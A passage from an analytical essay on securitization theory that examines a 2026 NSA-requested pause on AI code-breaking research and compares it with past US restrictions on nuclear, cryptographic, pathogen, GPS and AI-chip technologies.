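Withholding the names is reasonable, because a rival who knows which system is weak knows where to look. But foreign laboratories now know from the announcement that a search for weaknesses of this kind can succeed.

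Secrecy also makes the repair harder to plan. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people without solid information will panic and rush. A hurried replacement of encryption costs more than a planned one and can knock important systems offline. Administrators who don't know which methods are weak can't replace those first, so they have to rush to replace everything.

Independent experts could normally help, but Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret. If they spoke out, they would lose access to the most important event of their careers. NIST (2026), the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, based on "recent research results reported by Anthropic". Soghoian takes this to mean the published lattice papers. NIST did not mention the private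 findings.

### The NSA's three proposals

The pause may be only a first step. Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had drafted rules and shared them with AI companies. Under the draft, people in the industry would need a government security clearance for sensitive cryptographic work, and the NSA would see any significant code-breaking result first. Companies would also have to limit customers' use of AI to find weaknesses in encryption.

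Anthropic and OpenAI have already begun to do the last of these. They said they were strengthening the safeguards on their commercial and internal models so that the models would not help develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. This is hard to do precisely, because an engineer testing a bank's encryption and a thief planning to break it may ask the same question. A company can refuse both, or it can watch its customers more closely to find out who they are and why they are asking.

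According to Geo News, Reuters could not determine whether the proposals would become formal requirements, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. Existing law does not obviously authorize all of them. Classification rarely applies to private research, and the "born classified" rule covers only nuclear work. The Commerce Department could use export controls to stop a company from sharing unpublished methods with foreigners.

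The government may not need a law to stop AI research on code-breaking. Companies want its goodwill when they release new models, and three have reportedly stopped such work because the NSA asked. An informal arrangement is quick to set up, but a researcher who objects has no rule to challenge in court.

Who the rules cover matters as much as whether they are legally binding. If they cover only AI companies, a professor in Ohio could still download a Chinese open-weight model and use it to look for weaknesses in encryption. Extending them to universities would restrict far more people than any previous American control on cryptography research.

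Foreign researchers would probably suffer most. The government normally grants clearances only to citizens, so the rule could exclude permanent residents, whom the June order on Anthropic's models did not restrict. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve their most important cryptographic research for American staff. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' work and then forbid them to read it. Cryptography is an unusually international field, and Europeans helped design the post-quantum standards that Americans are now hurrying to adopt.

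### The tools of 1977 to 1981

In the earlier dispute over academic cryptography, officials mostly tried to control results that researchers already had, through patent secrecy orders and, from 1981, a voluntary review of papers. The 2026 request stops the work before researchers have anything to publish.

The proposed first look resembles the 1981 review, which let researchers appeal and publish regardless of the outcome, but nobody has reported that they would keep those rights. Security clearances would let researchers judge how much secrecy was necessary, which the academics who designed the 1981 review could not do, but the researchers would have to promise never to discuss the secrets they had seen.

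The NSA is also in a stronger position than it was then, when it had to persuade a few dozen professors at different universities, any of whom could ignore it. In 2026 it could stop much of the leading work by persuading three companies.

### The case for the pause

The main argument is that defenders need time. A common way to describe the problem, due to the cryptographer Michele Mosca, uses three lengths of time. Data must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the encryption takes *y* years, and an attack becomes practical in *z* years. Some secrets will be exposed if:

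*x* + *y* > *z*

A hospital might need to keep its records private for ten years and need three years to change its encryption. If an attack becomes practical in eight years, a record sent just before the change will stay sensitive until year 13, five years after the attack becomes practical. The hospital can reduce the danger by changing its encryption faster, which lowers *y*, and a pause helps by raising *z*. Only delaying the attack can protect messages that a foreign government has already copied, because new encryption doesn't cover those copies.

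Some equipment will also take a long time to replace. The NSA warned that the encryption built into a device's basic software may be difficult to update during the device's working life, so owners might have to buy new hardware.

The second argument concerns theft. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China could steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Secrecy might not prevent this, but China can't steal a discovery the companies haven't made. A pause also suits this research better than most science. If a full attack needs a great deal of computing power, only a few organisations can attempt it, and one that chooses not to use that much is unlikely to find the attack by accident.

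Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a different argument on a podcast broadcast on 6 December. He called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and thought the government was right to decide how companies did it and "who sees what when". A broken encryption standard would harm millions of people who have never dealt with OpenAI, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to OpenAI. But this argument only addresses who should decide, and the government could still decide badly. OpenAI also needs the government's goodwill, so Altman had reason to agree in public. A day earlier, his company had joined Anthropic in endorsing an article against slowing this kind of research.

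### The case against it

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, wrote that article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Goldwasser (2026) accepts that researchers should be careful about how they disclose a dangerous finding and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she objects to slowing discovery itself. People trust an encryption method because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and nobody can assume that mathematics will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view is common among cryptographers. Blaze (2026), who found the flaw in the Clipper chip in 1994, wrote "We can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" on 30 November, before the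 NSA's request became public.

The pause could do the most harm to defence. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, published by the think tank ITIF, argues that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. The risk is greater now because officials are telling everyone to move to post-quantum standards, which experts have studied for less time than the methods they replace. In 2022 two researchers in Belgium used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate for those standards, when hardly anyone depended on it yet. AI models might find any similar fault in the chosen standards, but the companies with the best models have reportedly stopped looking. The paused research would also help cryptographers re-estimate how long current encryption will last, which NIST has asked them to do.

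Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, and that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". One of Reuters' sources said the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and mentioned estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. On that estimate, a Chinese laboratory could match the models Anthropic had in October by about January 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and their critical systems earlier, but many other organisations will take longer.

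The 90-day figure is a rough guide to models in general, and a Chinese laboratory would also have to commit the computing power and know what to try. Still, it suggests that an American pause might gain months but not years. That could be worthwhile if the most important systems switch to new encryption in that time. If they don't, a rival might find the attack first and keep it secret, and Americans who had stopped looking would not know how much of their encryption the rival could break.

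A first look would also let the NSA use a weakness before anyone repaired it, since the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. Soghoian asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses. The government has a process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. Only people with access to classified information can say what the NSA knew. The agency issued its December warning sooner than the companies expected, which counts somewhat against the suspicion, since an agency that relied on the weaknesses would have little reason to hurry people away from the affected encryption.

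### Reactions after 6 December

The Reuters report brought objections within a day. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that large companies and independent experts were arguing, much as Martin Hellman had in the 1970s, that controls on research would hurt national security. Vegter (2026) argued in *Encryption isn't broken. The way AI labs handled it is*, a column of 8 December, that the fear about encryption is overblown and the NSA's wish to control research is the greater worry.

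*AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described the pause, together with unexplained advice to upgrade, as the country's whole strategy "for now". Neither the NSA nor the companies have given a date or a condition for ending the pause. The spread of post-quantum encryption would be a natural condition, since an attack on the old methods matters less once people stop using them. But some old equipment will remain in use for many years, so officials could justify continuing the pause long after most of the internet has switched.

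## What the cases share and whether any was desecuritized

Each of the nine cases began with a claim that something vital was in danger, and in all but one an exceptional measure took effect. In the remaining case, open model weights, American officials have considered restrictions since 2024 but have so far imposed none.

| Case | Who claimed what threat, and to what | Exceptional measure | Effect on surveillance, secrecy and openness | What ended it |
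|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear research | Physicists, then Congress: a rival's atomic bomb, to the nation | Law making weapons knowledge secret from the start | Private work can be secret; a court stopped a magazine article | Civilian science opened in the 1950s; weapons still secret |
| Cryptography | NSA: loss of foreign intelligence and safe codes, to the nation | Secrecy orders, export licences | Few papers censored; weak encryption in many products | New export rules in 1996 and 2000 |
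| Telephone records | Bush administration: terrorists, to the nation | Bulk collection | Database of most Americans' calls; secret legal reasoning | A leak in 2013, a new law in 2015 |
| Pathogen research | Congress, officials, some scientists: attacks and accidents, to the public | Background checks, funding bans | Costlier research; disputed papers published | Only the request to cut the papers ended |
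| Research ties with China | Justice Department: theft, to the economy and armed forces | The China Initiative | Fear, departures, fewer joint projects | Programme closed in 2022; investigations continue |
| AI chips | Commerce Department: Chinese military AI, to the nation | Licences, checks on data centre customers | More monitoring of companies | Only the worldwide quotas ended |
| Open weights | Officials and some AI companies: misuse and Chinese models, to the nation and public | None on open weights | Publication remains legal | Nothing to end |
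| Model releases | White House, Commerce Department: hacking, to the nation | Licence order, reviews before release | Two models offline; secret testing | Order lifted after 18 days; reviews continue |
| Code-breaking by AI | NSA: broken encryption, to state secrets and the public | Requested pause | Research stopped; weak systems unnamed | Nothing yet |

### Requests that become rules

Restrictions on research often start as requests. American physicists agreed to withhold papers on fission in 1940, and six years later Congress made secrecy compulsory. A government board asked two journals to leave details out of flu papers in 2011, and by 2026 the government had banned funding for such experiments. The NSA asked AI companies to pause code-breaking research, and within months it was drafting rules that would require security clearances.

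Academic cryptography is the exception, since no compulsory review followed the voluntary one of the 1980s. Most of those researchers did not otherwise depend on the NSA, but flu researchers depended on federal grants, and AI companies need officials' goodwill to release their models. Requests are probably more likely to become rules when the people who receive them already depend on the government.

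With chips, the rules came first. Nvidia then added monitoring of its own that went beyond what the law required.

### Powers that outgrow their purpose

In all three cases, officials stretched a power before any opponent could argue against it. Congress wrote Section 215 for records relevant to an investigation, and a secret court let the NSA use it to collect records of nearly everyone's calls. The China Initiative was a campaign against economic espionage, but the largest group of its indictments accused academics of hiding Chinese affiliations. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used a regulation about the military intelligence services of a few countries to stop foreigners everywhere from using two AI models.

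Nuclear secrecy shrank instead. Officials could remove information from Restricted Data but not add to it, so any change they made on their own was towards openness. The law was so sweeping to begin with that it is an odd model for restraint, but it suggests that the direction in which officials may adjust a rule matters as much as how strict the rule is at first.

### Burdens on foreign nationals

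The select agent rules kept some foreigners out of laboratories, and Section 702 lets agencies read the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The clearances the NSA has proposed would exclude most foreigners from sensitive work on cryptography. These measures fall on foreigners partly because of the legal tools available, such as export controls and visa rules, which apply to foreigners by design. Foreigners also can't vote against the officials who write the rules.

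American citizens have also come under suspicion, including Gang Chen, the MIT professor whose charges prosecutors dropped. A rule aimed at foreigners can also affect everyone, as the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models did. The telephone programme departs furthest from the pattern because it mostly collected Americans' records.

### Secrecy about the reasons for secrecy

The NSA could not name the countries whose codes it feared losing, and in 2026 AI companies would not name the encryption in which they had found weaknesses. Both had good reasons, but the public cannot judge reasons it isn't allowed to hear. The Atomic Energy Commission had a worse reason for hiding its records of radiation experiments on people, which it did partly because it feared lawsuits.

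Outsiders who see the secret evidence sometimes side with officials. In 2014, the watchdog rejected the telephone programme but judged Section 702 valuable.

Officials have sometimes made their reasons public. The Commerce Department published its case for the chip rules, and the concerns about the flu experiments were widely known.

### Why objects are easier to control than ideas

Controls are easiest to enforce where a technology needs a scarce material or machine, as bombs need uranium or plutonium and frontier models need thousands of chips. They are harder to enforce on things that people can copy, such as encryption software and model weights, or that reproduce, such as pathogens.

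This helps explain why controls on chips have grown since 2022 while the control on weights never took effect. The code-breaking pause is an attempt to control ideas, so it will probably work only while an attack needs more computing power than most people can get.

### Four ways out of security

Wæver wrote more about how an issue becomes securitized than about how it becomes desecuritized. In *Reconstructing desecuritisation*, Lene Hansen (2011) sorted later research into four forms of desecuritization.

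- **Change through stabilization:** the conflict remains, but the two sides feel safe enough to treat parts of it as ordinary politics.
- **Replacement:** one threat leaves the security agenda as another joins it. In one study, Turkey stopped treating Syria and Iran as threats while northern Iraq became one.
- **Rearticulation:** people find a political solution to the problem behind the threat. Denmark fought two wars over its border with German states in the nineteenth century. A referendum settled the border in 1920, and it is now hardly a political issue.
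- **Silencing:** an issue disappears because nobody listens to the people it affects. After the civil war in Sierra Leone, aid programmes saw male ex-fighters as a danger to peace and paid to help them return to civilian life. They classed women who had fought as victims, and the women missed out on the money.

Change through stabilization comes from Wæver's account of détente, the easing of the Cold War in Europe. Western governments, which had public support at home, mainly feared Soviet armies. Communist governments lacked that support and feared almost any contact between their citizens and the West. Once they called a protest a security threat, they could crush it, with Soviet tanks if necessary. More pressure from the West only gave them a better excuse to do so.

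West German leaders such as Willy Brandt therefore accepted the existing order, hoping to change it later. Once the communist governments felt less threatened, the two sides could negotiate over which kinds of trade, travel and criticism were normal and which were interference. Much of the argument about human rights in the 1970s and 1980s was about this distinction.

The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell suddenly in 1989. In earlier crises, a new leader had called for order and the rest of the elite had obeyed, but this time nobody wanted to make the call. Wæver describes this as a speech act that failed. He thinks détente helped soften these governments but does not credit it with bringing them down. Détente also had a moral drawback, because it meant helping stabilise repressive governments.

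### Is it always possible, or desirable?

Andreas Behnke, whose work Hansen discusses, thinks that when one threat is desecuritized, another inevitably replaces it. He draws on the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who held that a political community cannot exist without an enemy. The Danish border dispute is some evidence against Behnke's view, since the minorities on either side of the border did not turn to new threats once it was over.

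Roe (2004), in *Securitization and Minority Rights*, thought that desecuritization might be "logically impossible" for some minorities, because a group that wants to keep its identity must treat that identity as something to defend. Nuclear weapons design may be a similar case, as it is hard to imagine people discussing it as an ordinary technical subject. In a later reply to a critic, Roe described desecuritization more practically, as undoing what the state had done. The state could let the minority organise, stop secret police surveillance and make the minority's demands legal again, even if some people remained afraid.

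In *Security and the democratic scene* (2004), Claudia Aradau argued that analysts had treated desecuritization too much as a technical matter. She asked whether people want a politics of slow procedures and rules that apply to everyone, or one of fast decisions that exclude an enemy. She preferred emancipation to both security and desecuritization. In *Securitization theory and securitization studies* (2006), Taureck replied that the theory only explains what happens when someone calls an issue a security matter, and that whether anyone should do so is a separate question.

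Taureck later took up that question under the name Rita Floyd. In *Symposium introduction*, Floyd argues that securitization is permissible only if the threat is real and existential, the expected good outweighs the harm, and milder methods are less likely to work. Securitization becomes a duty if ordinary politics has already failed. Desecuritization is also a duty once the threat is gone, or immediately if the securitization was unjust from the start. Officials should preferably announce it, end the measures at once and repair the damage. In *Just Termination of Securitization* (2019), Floyd adds that desecuritization is a series of actions rather than a final state, so observers can date and judge it.

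Fiona de Londras, a law professor, pointed out in a reply to Floyd that some security measures have no natural end. Seventeen days after the attacks of September 2001, the United Nations Security Council ordered every member state to change its criminal law against terrorist financing, and it intended the changes to be permanent. Nobody has to decide when such a measure should end. The 2026 ban on funding dangerous pathogen research also has no expiry date.

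### A three-part test

These theories suggest a test that an issue has been desecuritized only if the claim of a threat fades, the exceptional measure ends, and neither returns in another form. The Justice Department closed the China Initiative without giving up its claim that China posed a threat, and the NSA tried to weaken encryption in secret after it could no longer restrict it openly.

The end of deliberate errors in the Global Positioning System (GPS) meets the test best. The American military built GPS, and from March 1990 the Pentagon added errors to the civilian signal so that enemies could not use it for precise attacks. This feature, called Selective Availability, could throw off a civilian receiver's position reading by about 100 metres.

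The feature caused problems from the start. *GPS SA Event Talking Points*, a government briefing sheet, records that the Pentagon turned the errors off in September 1990 to support the war against Iraq, in which many American troops carried civilian receivers. It turned them on again in July 1991.

Civilian engineers also found a way around the errors, as Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) explains. A station whose exact position is known can compare it with the position that GPS gives. If GPS puts the station 70 metres too far east, a ship nearby will have roughly the same error and can correct for it once the station broadcasts the difference. According to *Selective Availability*, a page on the government's GPS website, the US Coast Guard ran a network of such stations, so one part of the government was cancelling out errors that another part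 had added.

In 1996 President Clinton promised to end the deliberate errors in civilian GPS signals by 2006 and ordered yearly reviews from 2000. In the first year of reviews, the Pentagon recommended ending the errors. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) said that ending them would have "minimal impact on national security", partly because the military could now block GPS in a single region. He did not mention that his advisers hoped a better free signal would discourage Europe from building its own system, Galileo, or that he ordered the Pentagon to keep the ability to restore the errors. Both facts appear in memos released by the Clinton Presidential Library (2026).

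Sixteen months later, the attacks of 11 September 2001 gave the government an obvious occasion to use that ability, but six days after them it repeated that it had no intention of bringing the errors back. In 2007 it decided to buy the next generation of satellites without the feature. Regional blocking is arguably a different measure, because it affects a war zone rather than every sailor and surveyor in the world, and armies have long jammed enemy radio signals.

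The GPS case also bears on whether officials should announce a desecuritization. Hansen points out that nobody can desecuritize an issue by declaring it no longer a threat, since the declaration uses the language of security. Floyd prefers a public announcement. The GPS announcement seems to have helped, because it gave the government a public promise to keep in 2001.

| Case | Has the threat claim faded? | Has the measure ended? | Has either returned? |
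|---|---|---|---|
| GPS errors | Yes | Yes, in 2000 | No |
| Civilian nuclear science and power | Yes | Yes, by 1959 | No |
| Nuclear weapons research | No | No | Never left |
| Publishing and exporting cryptography | Largely, by 2000 | Largely, by 2000 | Partly, in 2026 |
| European détente | Partly, until 1989 | Partly, until 1989 | Yes, in the early 1980s |
| Telephone records | No | Yes, in 2015 | A smaller version, until 2019 |
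| Pathogen research | No | Only the request to cut two papers | Yes, as limits on funding |
| Research ties with China | No | The named programme | Reportedly |
| AI chips | No | The worldwide quotas | Yes, as narrower rules |
| Open weights | No | No measure to end | Not applicable |
| Model releases | No | The June order | Yes, as secret reviews |
| Code-breaking by AI | No | No | Never left |

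Desecuritization is possible, but only GPS and civilian nuclear research were clearly desecuritized. Cryptography would have qualified, or come close, at almost any time from 2000 until 2026, when the NSA asked companies to stop research for reasons much like those its director had given around 1980. University researchers can still publish, so the old restrictions have not returned for them, but the case shows that desecuritization is always provisional. Hansen says the same of rearticulation, since people can always reopen a dispute that seemed settled.

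Détente does not count as desecuritization. The communist governments allowed more contact with the West but kept their secret police, and Poland imposed martial law in 1981. The old restrictions ended only when those governments fell. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 revived the fear of war in Europe, but that fear was a response to a new attack.

The telephone records case fails the test for a different reason, which is that officials never stopped warning about terrorism. Even so, the situation improved, because the NSA stopped collecting records of almost everyone's calls. That change mattered more to the people in the database than whether officials still described terrorism as a threat.

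### What makes governments reverse

Commerce played a part in all the clearest reversals. Companies wanted to build reactors in the 1950s and sell strong encryption in the 1990s, and by 2000 many industries relied on GPS. *GPS SA Factsheet*, a government paper, credited the system's worldwide dominance to the American policy of giving away the signal and receiver design details. Businesses that profit from openness also keep defending it after the public loses interest. But flu researchers and scientists with Chinese colleagues have no comparable industry behind them. A company such as Nvidia can also have its own reasons to monitor people.

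Foreign supply strengthens the commercial argument, though its effect depends on the supplier. Much foreign encryption came from friendly countries, and Galileo was a European project. In both cases American officials worried about losing customers or influence to allies, though Europe still built Galileo. Chinese open-weight models, by contrast, have made some officials want more restrictions.

The threat of a court ruling has often led the government to back down. It did so over *The Progressive*, Bernstein's program and Anthropic's models before judges could settle the main questions. This helped the government's opponents but left officials free to try again. Criminal trials put more pressure on the China Initiative because prosecutors had to prove their claims or drop them.

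Publicity has limits too. Edward Snowden's disclosures helped end the telephone programme, but surveillance under Section 702, whose supporters could point to clear successes, kept growing.

Similarly, expiry dates helped to end the GPS errors and the telephone programme, but did not help to end Section 702 before 2026. A deadline forces officials to justify a measure, so it is most likely to end measures that are hard to justify.

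Reversal is also easier when the agency has an alternative. The Pentagon could block GPS regionally, and the NSA could still ask telephone companies for a suspect's records. The reversals look less generous because officials could partly replace the powers they gave up. But the replacements affected far fewer people, and an agency with no alternative will probably fight much harder to keep its powers.

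### Weaknesses of the comparison

The nine cases all involve issues that somebody securitized or tried to, so they cannot show how often an alarm leads to exceptional measures. They may also make restrictions look more permanent than they usually are. In 1974, for example, biologists voluntarily paused some gene-splicing experiments. The National Institutes of Health issued safety rules two years later, then relaxed them as scientists learned more about the risks. Cases like this are easy to leave out because they never became security matters. GPS and détente may make restrictions look less permanent, since they are worth adding only because they looked like reversals.

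Most of the evidence is American, and the United States has courts, newspapers and archives that expose such measures and sometimes help end them. Restrictions in China or the Soviet Union may have lasted longer and left fewer public records. The American cases are also not independent, because the NSA had a leading role in four of the nine.

The AI cases are also recent. Nuclear secrecy took eight years to loosen substantially, the GPS errors lasted ten, the collection of telephone records lasted fourteen, and export controls on encryption lasted longer still. The American controls on AI chips were only four years old in late 2026, so their survival is little evidence that they are permanent.

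Another researcher could also score the cases differently. E-International Relations' *The Absence of Methodology in Securitisation Theory* criticizes studies in this field for rarely discussing their methods. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a threat claim has "faded". Someone who puts more weight on the demands for access to encrypted messages after 2000 could conclude that cryptography failed the test for desecuritization well before 2026.

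The most serious weakness of this comparison is that it may miss harms that restrictions prevented. If secrecy stopped a terrorist from making a virus or delayed a country's bomb, there may be no public evidence of it, and officials who know may be unable to say. The harms that restrictions caused are easier to find because scientists complain, prosecutions collapse and researchers can measure how many fewer papers people wrote. A comparison based on public records will therefore tend to make restrictions look worse than they were.
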